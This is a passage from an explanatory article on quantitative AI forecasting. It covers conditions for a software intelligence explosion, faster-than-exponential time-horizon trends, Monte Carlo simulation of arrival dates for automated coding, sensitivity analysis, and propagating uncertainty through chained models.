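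Roodman suggests that the model may leave out too much, or that people may be looking back on an improbable success, since nobody would be around to study the failures.

The forecast for this century needs similar caution. Under the preferred fit, the chance that output never explodes is about 10⁻⁶⁹. But by the d/(1 − b) formula, infinite output in 2047 implies that the first doubling after 2019 takes only about nine years, when the previous one took about 19. Growth since 1960 has also fallen steadily further behind the fitted model's predictions. Roodman ran 10,000 simulated paths with new parameters drawn for each, which accounts for uncertainty about B but not about the equation. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, and takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks and that collapse is as possible as a boom.

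### Returns to research

For AI, forecasters often calculate b from the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Each doubling of efficiency then needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, doubling its efficiency also doubles the speed of research. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives

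b = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Doublings therefore get faster if r is above 1 and slower if it is below 1. The AI Futures Project applies this conversion to its older model, the one behind *AI 2027*. That model used an r of 1.56 in one place and 2.77 in another, which correspond to b values of 0.78 and 0.64.

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated r in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Tadepalli compares published figures and lists Davidson and Houlden's central estimate from computer vision as 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If the first doubling takes a year, the model reaches infinity in about 9 years with an r of 1.2 and in 2.5 years with an r of 3.6. At 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last and the model never reaches infinity, although the central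 estimate alone would suggest that it definitely does.

Even an r above 1 may not be enough for infinite growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that such growth is harder to reach than economics-style models suggest, because the generation time, the time to go once around the feedback loop, has to approach zero rapidly. Suppose each doubling must take at least a month because each new model has to be trained. With a first doubling of one year and a b of 0.8, the first twelve doublings still take 4.7 years and multiply the measure by about 4,100. After that, the measure doubles once a month, which is extremely fast but never infinite. When Lifland and colleagues added training time to the AI Futures Project's model in August 2026, the chance of very fast progress fell.

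Growth can also accelerate forever without reaching infinity in finite time, even with no minimum doubling time. If successive doublings take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total time they take grows without limit. The probability of "explosive growth" therefore depends on whether the forecaster defines it as accelerating growth, reaching infinity or reaching some finite level.

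### Two conditions at once

Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, studies the conditions for a software intelligence explosion, in which better software keeps accelerating AI progress while hardware and the number of human researchers stay fixed. Standard models treat research labour as one quantity, which implies that enough copies of a mediocre AI can replace any brilliant researcher. Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks that all have to be done, and distinguishes two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of work it gets out of each unit of compute when doing them.

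An explosion needs both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI gets through its own tasks ever faster but research still has to wait for humans to do theirs. If only capability improves, the same compute has to cover more and more tasks and the total supply of AI labour doesn't grow. Tadepalli calculates a return for each, and progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1:

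efficiency returns = e ÷ g

capability returns = k × s × h ÷ ((1 − σ) × g)

| Input | Point estimate | Range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| e: growth in efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | Falling cost of reaching a fixed test score, pooled with three estimates from AI training |
| g: growth in research labour | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | Staff numbers at AI companies since late 2022 |
| h: growth in time horizons | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | A doubling time of 131 days since 2023 |
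| s: share of h due to software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | A published split between better algorithms and more training compute |
| k: how quickly work thins out at longer task lengths | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | Human completion times on 96 test tasks |
| σ: how easily one research task substitutes for another | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | Values used in economic models, since no direct estimate exists |

The three growth rates are in natural logarithms per year, so an e of 0.92 means that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year.

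Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers capability from time horizons. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, and that the share of work in tasks above a given length follows a power law with exponent k. Each doubling of the horizon then automates the same fraction of the remaining human work, about 60% at the point estimate. The factor s removes the part of the trend that comes from extra training compute. The factor 1 − σ reflects how much the remaining human tasks slow down everything else.

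A single run at the point estimates gives efficiency returns of 1.07 and capability returns of 3.45. Both are above 1, so the answer is an explosion. Tadepalli then drew the six inputs at random 200,000 times:

| | Point estimate | Simulated median | 95% interval | Share above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
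| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

An explosion occurs in 49% of the draws, even though the point estimates imply one. Most of the difference comes from uncertainty about efficiency. Its point estimate exceeds the threshold by only 7%, while its standard deviation is a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, which alone lowers the chance of an explosion to 56%. The capability condition lowers it by another seven percentage points, because capability grows slowly in some of the draws where efficiency grows fast.

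If the two conditions were independent, both would hold in about 48% of draws (56% of 85%). The simulated figure is slightly higher because both returns are divided by g, so slow growth in research labour raises them together. This correlation can raise the figure only slightly, since the chance of meeting both conditions can't exceed 56%, the chance of meeting the harder one. Checking only the central values can be misleading, because each can meet its condition even when the chance of meeting both is below one half.

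The point estimate for capability returns is also well above the simulated median, mainly because Tadepalli's point estimates for k and σ lie above the middle of the ranges used in the simulation, rather than because of Jensen's inequality. Evaluating the formula at the medians of the input distributions gives about 1.9, close to the simulated 2.01.

Tadepalli also calculated which inputs matter most for the yes-or-no answer. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove, on average, 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. The rest depends on how efficiency growth combines with the other inputs. None of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth produce an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Learning the growth rate of time horizons more precisely would remove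 almost none of the uncertainty, although it is one of the most closely watched numbers in AI forecasting.

The distribution for efficiency growth understates the disagreement among its sources. The four estimates run from 0.09 to 1.17, but Tadepalli set the width by averaging the sources' own error ranges, which ignores how far apart the estimates are. The resulting 95% range, 0.42 to 2.02, excludes the lowest estimate. Treating each source's weight as the probability that it is right would put a one-in-six chance on efficiency growth of around 0.09, where the efficiency condition almost never holds. This changes the range of efficiency growth a lot, but by a rough calculation the overall chance of meeting the condition is about 57%, almost the same as before, because half the weight is on the estimate of 1.17.

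Other choices matter more, such as which research inputs to count. Tadepalli counts only people, and the upper end of the range for g, 1.15, comes from also counting the compute used for experiments. At that value, the efficiency returns are 0.80 and a single run gives no explosion. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it is a share of draws from ranges chosen to span the evidence. The evidence is also patchy, because staff growth is measured mostly since late 2022 and the main efficiency estimate covers only April 2024 to November 2025.

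### A no that hides a 38% chance

A single run of the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Project's model errs in the opposite direction. The model's developers think an intelligence explosion would come mainly from better research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions and selecting and interpreting experiments. Tadepalli's model treats AI with better taste than the best humans only as a gain in efficiency.

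A simplified case isolates the effect of taste by assuming that AI already does all AI research and that only its taste improves. Whether each doubling of the speedup from AI then takes less time than the last depends on how much more valuable a top researcher's experiments are than a median researcher's, how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

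At the median parameters, ideas get harder to find at a rate of 0.315 and taste improves at a rate of 0.248. The result is

b = 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2

so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, and progress driven by taste alone slows down. But doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they do so at least as aggressively as in the *AI 2027* model, with a b below 0.7. Taste would have to improve only 27% faster than the median estimate to bring b down to 1.

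If people read the two single runs as yes-or-no forecasts, they will treat a 49% chance as a certainty in Tadepalli's model and a 38% chance as an impossibility in the AI Futures Project's. When an outcome depends on only one condition, a run that gives the median result at least shows whether the probability is above or below 50%. The AI Futures Project's "no" is consistent with its 38% probability, but Tadepalli's "yes" is on the wrong side of 50% because an explosion has to meet two conditions.

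The 38% describes the simplified case and is not the model's probability of a fast intelligence explosion. In the full model, computing power keeps growing and better coding also helps. The authors compared how long the new and older models take to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. The new model is at least as fast as the older model's median in 38% of cases, which matches the earlier figure by coincidence. Comparing b alone would suggest only 17%.

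The parameters have since moved towards acceleration. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues reported that Lifland had raised the estimated rate at which taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3, after seeing results from a forthcoming evaluation. Kokotajlo already used 3. (These figures are on a different scale from the 0.248 above.)

### Time horizons that grow faster than exponentially

Forecasters also disagree about b for METR's time horizons. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace, it grows forever but stays finite, so some tasks will always be too long for AI. Kokotajlo expects that AI will eventually beat humans at coding tasks of any length, and argues that the horizon must therefore reach infinity, through either steadily faster doublings or a sudden jump. His argument treats the horizon as the task length above which you would do better to hire a human. Someone who treats it only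 as a score on a set of test tasks has less reason to expect it to become infinite. The blogger titotal has also disputed the choice of curve.

One parameter of the AI Futures Project's model sets whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. METR reports that changing this parameter alone could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, switching to a steady exponential delayed the arrival by five years. The delay was only one year if the exponential used the recent doubling time of about four months.

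The same choice determines how much uncertainty about the required time horizon matters. Kokotajlo was unsure whether full coding automation needs a time horizon of one month or 100 years, a difference of about ten doublings. Suppose the one-month horizon is also ten doublings away and the first doubling takes 131 days. If every doubling takes the same time, the higher requirement adds more than three and a half years to the forecast. If each doubling takes 90% as long as the last, it adds about ten months, and at 80% it adds about two. Uncertainty about the required horizon therefore matters much less to a forecaster who is sure that growth is faster than exponential than to one who expects steady growth.

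METR's time horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 as a whole, but every 131 days from 2023 onwards. In April 2026 Jean-Stanislas Denain and Alexander Barry found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures they studied. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* attributes this acceleration to reasoning models. It could be the start of growth that keeps accelerating towards infinity, a lasting step up to a faster steady pace, or a temporary burst, and these are hard to tell apart after only a few doublings. In December 2025 Kokotajlo leaned towards a temporary burst, partly because other benchmarks had sped up too. Companies had begun to expand reinforcement learning (training by reward) rapidly in 2024 and could not keep up that rate, so he expected growth to fall back towards its long-run average.

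To be conservative, METR left faster-than-exponential growth in time horizon out of its simpler timelines model. It suspects that time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate the parameter for such growth. Without that parameter, the model gives zero probability to the kind of growth that would bring the earliest dates, even though the uncertainty about it remains.

Lifland and colleagues kept the parameter but now give more weight to coding uplift, partly because disagreement about the shape of the horizon trend led to very different forecasts. The shape matters less for uplift because, on Kokotajlo's estimates, the Automated Coder is only 4.25 doublings away. If each doubling took 90% as long as the last, the wait would fall from 21 months to 18. For a time horizon with 20 doublings to go and a first doubling of 131 days, the same assumption would cut the wait from about seven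 years to three.

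## Simulating a forecast from ranges of inputs

Kokotajlo's forecast that the Automated Coder is 21 months away depends on three numbers, and he was unsure of all of them. One could be low while another is high, and a Monte Carlo simulation shows how likely the different results are.

The AI Futures Project's three-parameter model from August 2026 is small enough to show every step. In symbols,

time to full coding automation = d × log₂((A − 1) ÷ (u − 1))

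where u is the present speed-up of programmers (the coding uplift), A is the speed-up at full automation, and d is the doubling time of u − 1. With Kokotajlo's medians (u = 2, A = 20, d = 5 months), the answer is 21.2 months.

### Twenty-seven runs instead of one

Trying a low, a middle and a high value for each input is a quick way to see what this single run leaves out. The middle values below are Kokotajlo's, and the low and high values are illustrative.

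| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| u: present speed-up | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| A: speed-up at automation | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| d: doubling time in months | 3.5 | 5 | 7 |

Three values for each of three inputs make 27 combinations. The resulting waits have a median of 21.2 months and a mean of 21.9, both close to the single run's result. But the single run doesn't show their range, which is 7.6 to 44.0 months, or April 2027 to April 2030.

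The central estimate stays about the same because the ranges are nearly symmetric in their effect on the wait. Halving u − 1 adds one doubling time to the wait and doubling u − 1 removes one, so the errors cancel. Lopsided ranges would shift the central estimate. The 27 runs also don't show how likely each wait is, because a combination of three extreme values counts as much as a combination of three middle ones.

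### From a range to a distribution

Laboratories that calibrate instruments have the same problem. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a guide by a joint committee of measurement bodies, republished by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), gives them a standard procedure. The guide separates choosing a model and its input distributions, which takes expert judgement, from propagating and summarizing the uncertainty, which a computer can do.

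The forecaster begins by eliciting a range for each input, which means asking someone (perhaps themselves) for two values and how likely they think the true value is to fall between them. A range such as "between 3.5 and 7 months" is of little use until it is clear whether those are absolute limits or the 10th and 90th percentiles.

The evidence for u shows why this is difficult. METR thought its low figures, 1.04 to 1.2, were biased downwards because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part in the study. Kokotajlo thought the average of 4 reported by Anthropic employees was probably biased upwards. The illustrative range of 1.5 to 3 is narrower than the gap between these sources, so someone who took both seriously would widen it.

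A constant bias matters less for the doubling time, because it affects the earlier and later surveys alike. The bigger problem is that the surveys measured different things. The 1.25 for September 2025 is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 for the following spring is a geometric mean.

It also helps to choose the ranges before seeing the forecast they produce, because a forecaster who already has a date in mind can easily adjust a range until the model produces that date. The AI Futures Project's forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing their parameters, but they disclose that Lifland saw the simple model's output before setting the uplift parameters.

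Elicited ranges go out of date too. The blogger thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that by November 2026 AI progress had sped up in a way that Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance. Over the same period, Lifland's median date for an AI that could take over AI research moved from about 2030 to 2027. Events with a 4% chance happen one time in 25, so the speedup alone doesn't prove that the earlier ranges were too narrow, but Kokotajlo's August medians show only what he believed then.

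The next step is to fit a distribution to each range. Suppose the low and high values in the table are 10th and 90th percentiles. In a normal distribution these lie 1.28 standard deviations either side of the median, so for a lognormal distribution

σ = ln(high ÷ low) ÷ 2.56

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. For the doubling time this gives ln(7 ÷ 3.5) ÷ 2.56, or 0.27.

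For the two speed-ups, it makes sense to fit the lognormal to u − 1 and A − 1 instead of u and A, because the formula fails if u is below 1. A normal distribution for u with the same 10th and 90th percentiles would put about 1.6% of its draws below 1. The software would return an error for each of these draws, and a forecaster who deleted the errors would remove the cases in which AI helps programmers least.

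### Draw, run, store and sort

To draw a value, the computer picks a random number between 0 and 1 and finds the input value with that much probability below it. If it picks 0.25 for the doubling time, for example, the draw is the 25th percentile, 4.2 months. It draws the other inputs in the same way, runs the formula and stores the result. (Drawing each input separately assumes that they are independent, and correlated inputs have to be drawn together.) Four runs might look like this:

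| u | A | d (months) | Wait (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 31 | 4.4 | 23.9 |
| 2.9 | 17 | 5.9 | 18.1 |
| 2.2 | 12 | 3.9 | 12.5 |
| 1.4 | 24 | 6.6 | 38.6 |

After many thousands of runs, the computer sorts the stored waits from shortest to longest. With 10,000 runs, the 1,000th wait is the 10th percentile, the 5,000th is the median and the 9,000th is the 90th percentile. The probability of arrival before a given date is the share of runs in which arrival happens before that date.

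With the distributions above, a long simulation gives a median of 20.9 months, a mean of 22.0 and an 80% interval from 12.2 to 33.3 months, or August 2027 to May 2029. The Automated Coder arrives before 2028 in about 28% of runs. In roughly one draw in 10,000, the present speed-up is higher than the required one, so the wait is negative. The forecaster should either count that draw as "already arrived" or exclude it as contrary to the facts.

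### Runs in which the event never happens

Some models produce runs in which the event never happens, and forecasters have to keep these runs in the results. They can store the result as infinity, as Roodman did, which most programming languages sort after everything else. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project also used infinity as an input. To allow for AI speeding up hardware production, Halstead capped the time from the Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. Each run used a cap of two years, five years, ten years or infinity (no cap), with equal probability.

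Suppose a forecaster adds to the worked example an illustrative 15% chance that progress stalls for good before coding is automated. About 1,500 of the 10,000 runs now end in "never". The median rises from 20.9 to 22.7 months, and the 90th percentile becomes "never" because fewer than 90% of runs reach automated coding. Both values correctly summarize the forecaster's new beliefs.

The mean is again not useful, since it is infinite with the "never" runs and still 22.0 months without them. Many programs stop at a fixed year, and recording the unfinished runs as arriving in that year, a common compromise, makes the problem worse because the mean then depends on the year the programmer chose. The mean wait is about 5 years with a cut-off at 2050 and more than 12 years with a cut-off at 2100, while the median is 22.7 months in either case. OIML similarly notes that some distributions have no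 mean or standard deviation, but that it is always possible to give an interval.

It helps to report the probability of arrival by a few useful dates, along with the chance of arrival and the median. If the program stops at 2100, the remaining runs should be labeled "not by 2100", because they don't show whether arrival would come later or never.

### How many runs are enough

Random draws make the results slightly different each time. If a simulation has n independent runs and the true probability of the event is p, the standard error of the simulated probability is

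√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The sampling error in the 28% chance of arrival before 2028 is 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 runs and 0.14 with 100,000. Making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs. Percentiles also have sampling errors, which are larger where the results are sparse. With 1,000 runs, the error is about ten days for the median wait and nearly three weeks for the 90th percentile.

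Estimating the probability of a rare event takes more runs. An event with a 1% probability will occur in about 10 of 1,000 runs, give or take 3, so the estimate could easily be off by a third. If an event occurs in none of the 1,000 runs, its probability could still be as high as about 0.3%. Roodman plotted 99 simulated histories of the world economy, and one took off, which is consistent with a true rate of 2.2%.

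OIML suggests at least 200,000 runs for a 95% interval, and says that a million will often give the interval's length correctly to one or two significant digits. One can also run batches of 10,000 and stop once the results are stable to the precision needed. For a formula as short as this one, a million runs take seconds. When a single run takes hours, the guide allows 50 or 100 runs, whose mean and standard deviation are then used to define a normal curve, though this method would be a bad choice for a forecast in which some runs end in "never".

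Running a simulation more times reduces random sampling error but not uncertainty about the inputs. Tadepalli's 49% estimate for a software intelligence explosion came from 200,000 draws, so its sampling error is about a tenth of a percentage point. The uncertainty about how fast efficiency grows is much larger.

### How much the choice of distribution matters

Many distributions can fit the same low and high values. OIML recommends choosing the one that adds the least information to what is known, a rule called the principle of maximum entropy. If the forecaster knows only that an input lies between two limits, the principle gives a uniform distribution, in which every value between them is equally likely. If the forecaster knows only a best estimate and its standard deviation, it gives a normal distribution.

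The rule isn't fully neutral, because its result depends on how the forecaster expresses the input. A uniform distribution for the doubling time between 3.5 and 7 months gives a 43% chance of a doubling time below 5 months. A uniform distribution for the growth rate over the same range gives a 60% chance. With the other inputs at their medians, the median wait is 22.3 months with the first distribution and 19.8 months with the second. Lognormal distributions avoid this problem because a lognormal doubling time implies a lognormal growth rate with matching percentiles.

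Critics have objected that lognormal doubling times give too much weight to very fast progress. They raised this about the older timelines model behind *AI 2027*, in which one doubling time had a 10th percentile of half a month and a 90th percentile of 18 months. A lognormal with that range has a median of 3 months, a mean of 8 months, and a 0.75% chance of a doubling time under about three days. The proposed replacement was the inverse Gaussian, another distribution over positive values with a long upper tail. With the same mean and variance, it makes doubling times that short more than twenty times less likely.

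The replacement distribution still puts a 12% chance on a doubling time below half a month, compared with 10% for the lognormal, so it doesn't make fast progress in general less likely. The objection is right about the extreme tail, but most of the probability of fast progress comes from the range itself. A forecaster who finds a half-month doubling time implausible should therefore raise the 10th percentile. If doublings physically can't take less than some minimum time, the forecaster can also cut the distribution off there.

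The choice between a lognormal and a matching inverse Gaussian hardly matters when the range is narrower. For the illustrative doubling times of 3.5 to 7 months, both put about 9% of their probability below 3.5 months. A forecaster can check whether the choice matters by running the simulation with two or three reasonable distributions for the inputs with the widest ranges. If the answer changes much, the forecast depends on the shape of the tails, and the forecaster probably has little evidence about that.

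### Cheaper methods and where they fail

Linear error propagation approximates the formula with a straight line through the central estimate. The forecaster multiplies each input's standard deviation by the slope of the output with respect to that input, squares the results, adds them and takes the square root. In the worked example, with the speed-ups expressed as logarithms, u contributes 3.9 months, A contributes 4.1 and d contributes 5.7, which combine to a standard deviation of 8.1 months. Assuming a normal distribution gives an 80% interval of 10.9 to 31.6 months. Both ends are about a month and a half earlier than in the simulation, which is close enough for most purposes, and the arithmetic takes a minute on a calculator.

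The linear method fails when the formula curves sharply within the range of the inputs. In the accelerating model with a first doubling of one year, the time to infinity is 1 ÷ (1 − b) years, where b is the ratio of each doubling time to the last. At b = 0.9 this is 10 years, and the slope is 10 years for every change of 0.1 in b. If b could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.0, the linear method gives a range of 0 to 20 years, but the true range is 5 years to never. OIML recommends trying both the linear method and simulation in doubtful cases, and using the linear method for similar problems afterwards if the results agree.

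A grid of low, middle and high values handles nonlinearity better because it runs the actual formula, but its range is easy to misread as a probability interval. The 27-run grid spans 7.6 to 44.0 months, a range that contains about 97% of the runs in the simulation, rather than the 80% suggested by using the 10th and 90th percentiles of the inputs. The share is higher because three independent inputs are rarely all extreme in the same direction.

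Probabilities read off a grid are also coarse. Ten of the 27 combinations (37%) give an arrival date before 2028, compared with 28% in the simulation. If the deadline were two months earlier, the simulation's figure would drop to 18% and the grid's to 15%, because six of the grid's 27 dates fall within those two months.

The number of combinations also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Trying three values for each of METR's 8 parameters would take 6,561 runs, and doing the same for the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Project's full model would take more than five quadrillion. In a simulation, by contrast, the sampling error of a probability depends on the number of runs, not the number of inputs.

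Some forecasters avoid both problems by running a few scenarios, such as "fast", "central" and "slow". Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, point out that when several inputs change between scenarios, nobody can tell which input changed the result. The scenarios also have no probabilities unless someone assigns them.

### Which inputs cause the uncertainty

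Once a simulation has shown how uncertain a forecast is (uncertainty analysis), modellers can work out which inputs are responsible (sensitivity analysis). Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) complain in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* that modellers often confuse the two tasks.

The usual approach to sensitivity is to move one input at a time from its low to its high value and leave the others at their central values. Analysts often plot the results as a "tornado" diagram, with the longest bar at the top. The main alternative is to divide up the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the simulated results. An input's first-order share is

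S = Var(E[T | x]) ÷ Var(T)

where T is the wait and x is the input. To calculate it, hold x at one value, average the wait over all the other inputs, repeat for every value of x, and see how much those averages vary. S is the fraction of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the forecaster learned the true value of x. The total share also includes the input's interactions with others. According to *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (2022), these two measures, called Sobol' indices, are the most widely used of their kind.

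For the worked example, the two approaches give:

| Input | Wait as it goes from low to high (months) | Change (months) | First-order share | Total share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 26.2 to 16.2 | 10.0 | 22% | 24% |
| A | 15.8 to 26.4 | 10.6 | 25% | 27% |
| d | 14.9 to 29.7 | 14.9 | 50% | 53% |

Both approaches rank the doubling time as the most influential input. But varying one input at a time gives waits of only 14.9 to 29.7 months, while the 27 combinations give waits of 7.6 to 44.0 months. It also misses interactions between inputs. An extra month of doubling time adds 4.2 months to the wait at the median speed-ups, but 6.3 months if u is 1.5 and A is 40, because more doublings remain. In this model, interactions account for only about 3.5% of the variance. Learning the doubling time exactly would remove about half the variance but narrow the range of dates by only about 30%, since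 the standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

Interactions matter much more in forecasts with thresholds. Suppose an event occurs only if two independent quantities both exceed 1, and each has a central value of 0.9 and a 40% chance of exceeding 1. Moving one at a time never produces the event, because the other stays at 0.9, so neither input would appear to matter. A simulation that varies both produces the event in 16% of runs. Each input alone accounts for 29% of the variance in the yes-or-no result, and their interaction accounts for the remaining 43%.

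The problem gets worse as models gain inputs. Saltelli and colleagues picture the possible inputs as a cube and note that one-at-a-time changes all stay inside the largest ball that fits in it. With three inputs the ball fills about half the cube, and with ten it fills about 0.25%. One-at-a-time analysis is still the norm. Kozlova and Yeomans found that it dominated the 131 papers they reviewed on valuing flexible investments. It is attractive because it takes few runs and any change in the result must come from the one input that moved. It is also adequate for a linear model.

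Variance shares require a finite variance. If some runs end in "never", the variance of the date is infinite and the shares are meaningless. The forecaster can instead analyse a yes-or-no question, such as whether arrival comes before 2028, as Tadepalli did for the explosion. Another option is Monte Carlo filtering, in which the forecaster divides the stored runs by whether the event happened and compares the inputs of the two groups. In the worked example, the median doubling time is about 4.0 months among the runs with arrival before 2028 and 5.4 months among the rest. An input that looks the same in both groups probably has little influence on the answer, although it could still matter in combination with another.

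Forecasters can use these results to decide where better evidence would help most. An input with a large first-order share is worth measuring more carefully. Forecasters can safely turn an input back into a point estimate if its total share is close to zero. A small first-order share isn't enough, because the input may still affect the forecast through its interactions with other inputs.

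## Passing uncertainty through a chain of models

Kokotajlo's formula goes from three inputs to a date in one step. Many AI forecasts instead use a chain of models, in which the output of each model is an input to the next. The best-known kind, which Sarma and colleagues call compute-centric, typically starts with how much companies will spend on AI and how much computation each dollar will buy, which together give training compute. The forecaster multiplies training compute by software efficiency to get effective compute, then converts that into a capability measure such as a time horizon or benchmark score. The forecast date is when this measure reaches the level required for a milestone.

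Some chains stop earlier or estimate a different quantity. Epoch AI's interactive model combines algorithmic progress, investment and the cost of compute to estimate each year's probability that developers can afford the compute that transformative AI requires. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) also starts from investment but estimates a count of models, projecting 10 trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by 2026 and over 200 by 2030.

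### Three ways to hand over a result

Different people often build the different models in a chain, and uncertainty is easily lost between them. If one modeller publishes only a point estimate of training compute, the next modeller has only that number to use. The final range then includes only the uncertainty introduced after the last point estimate.

Publishing a range for each link is better than publishing a point estimate, because the next modeller can draw a value from each range and simulate the rest of the chain. But drawing from each range separately treats the links as independent, so a run may combine very high spending with a research budget that only makes sense if spending is low.

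The third method passes on whole simulated draws. The forecaster keeps a table with one row for each run and one column for each quantity, and each new link in the chain adds a column. If spending is high in one run, every link that depends on spending uses that same high value for that run. Anyone who wants to extend the chain needs the table itself, because percentiles of each column don't show which values occurred together.

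### How the errors add up

Effective compute is a product of spending, computation per dollar and software efficiency, so the variance of its logarithm is that of a sum:

σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + 2(ρ₁₂σ₁σ₂ + ρ₁₃σ₁σ₃ + ρ₂₃σ₂σ₃)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the total, and σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ are the standard deviations of the three links, all in orders of magnitude. ρ₁₂ is the correlation between the errors in links 1 and 2. A correlation of 1 means the errors always move together, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and −1 means they always move in opposite directions.

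Suppose the error in each link is normally distributed in logarithms with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude, and effective compute grows by a known 0.65 orders of magnitude a year.

| What the forecaster keeps | Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) | Standard deviation of the date | 80% interval around the median date | Chance of arrival at least two years early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
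| Only the last link's uncertainty | 0.5 | 0.8 years | ±1.0 years | 0.5% |
| All three, independent | 0.87 | 1.3 years | ±1.7 years | 7% |
| All three, fully correlated | 1.5 | 2.3 years | ±3.0 years | 19% |

The median date is the same in every row, but the chance of a very early arrival differs by a factor of about 40. The mean effective compute also moves much further above the median, to 7.3 times the median in the middle row and about 390 times in the bottom row.

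Real correlations usually lie between these cases. A correlation of 0.5 between each pair gives a standard deviation of 1.2 orders of magnitude, or 1.9 years.

The intervals are symmetric only because growth is constant. The AI Futures Project expects growth in compute and human labour to slow over time, which spreads the late side of its forecasts over more years. If growth fell to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, an error of 0.87 orders of magnitude would correspond to 2.9 years instead of 1.3.

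### Shared causes and shared data

Links are often correlated because they share a cause. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that companies improve their algorithms by running experiments, which take compute. In their model, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. They cite an estimate of about 0.95 for that multiple at OpenAI.

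If experimental and training compute grow together, a one-unit error in compute growth causes a 1.95-unit error in effective compute growth. A forecaster who sampled compute growth and algorithmic progress independently, from ranges with the same widths, would get a standard deviation of 1.38 units, which is 29% too small.

Negative correlation has the opposite effect. In the three-link example, a correlation of −0.25 between each pair cuts the standard deviation to 0.61 orders of magnitude, or 0.9 years. Heavy spending that bids up the price of chips would create a correlation of this kind. So can the way forecasters estimate their inputs, and Whitfill and colleagues provide an example of that too. They estimate past algorithmic progress as whatever part of the growth in time horizons is left after accounting for training compute:

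algorithmic growth = (time horizon growth ÷ k) − compute growth

where all growth rates are in logarithms and k, which they estimate at about 0.45, is the percentage by which time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%.

A time horizon that doubles every seven months then implies that effective compute grows nearly 14-fold a year. If training compute grew fourfold a year, algorithms must have contributed a factor of about 3.4, and if it grew sixfold, a factor of about 2.3. Sampling the two factors independently would also pair fourfold growth with 2.3 and sixfold growth with 3.4. Those pairs give totals of about 9 and 20, which contradict the data that the estimates came from. Independent sampling can therefore make a range too wide as well as too narrow.

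This cancellation is reliable only while compute and algorithms keep growing in the same proportion. Suppose compute growth, measured in orders of magnitude, halves while the rate of algorithmic progress stays the same. Effective compute then grows 6.8-fold a year if compute had been growing fourfold a year, but 5.6-fold if it had been growing sixfold. The forecaster again needs to know how much each factor contributed in the past, and the evidence on that is weak. The paper's central estimate for algorithmic progress is 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

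### A fitted line and the scatter around it

Many links are lines or curves that someone has fitted to past data. The forecaster may be wrong about where the line is, and individual AI models will also fall above or below it. For a straight line, the standard deviations are

for the line: s√(1/n + (x − x̄)²/S)

for a new model: s√(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/S)

where s is the typical scatter of the data around the line, n is the number of measurements, x is the scale of interest, x̄ is the average scale in the data, and S is the sum of the squared distances of the measured scales from x̄.

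Suppose a developer measures performance at five scales, each ten times the last, and fits a line to predict the performance of a model 100 times larger than the biggest. If individual models vary around the line with standard deviation s, the line's uncertainty at that point is 1.3s, and the uncertainty for a new model is 1.7s. With 20 measurements at each scale, the line's uncertainty falls to 0.3s, but the uncertainty for a new model is still a little over s. A forecaster who passes on only the line's uncertainty would leave out about 70% of the standard deviation for a new model.

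*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) calculates that errors at the ends of the range of scales affect such an extrapolation most. In its five-scale example, a measurement error at the largest scale shifts the forecast by the full size of the error. An error at the smallest scale shifts it 60% as much, in the opposite direction, and one at the middle scale shifts it only 20% as much.

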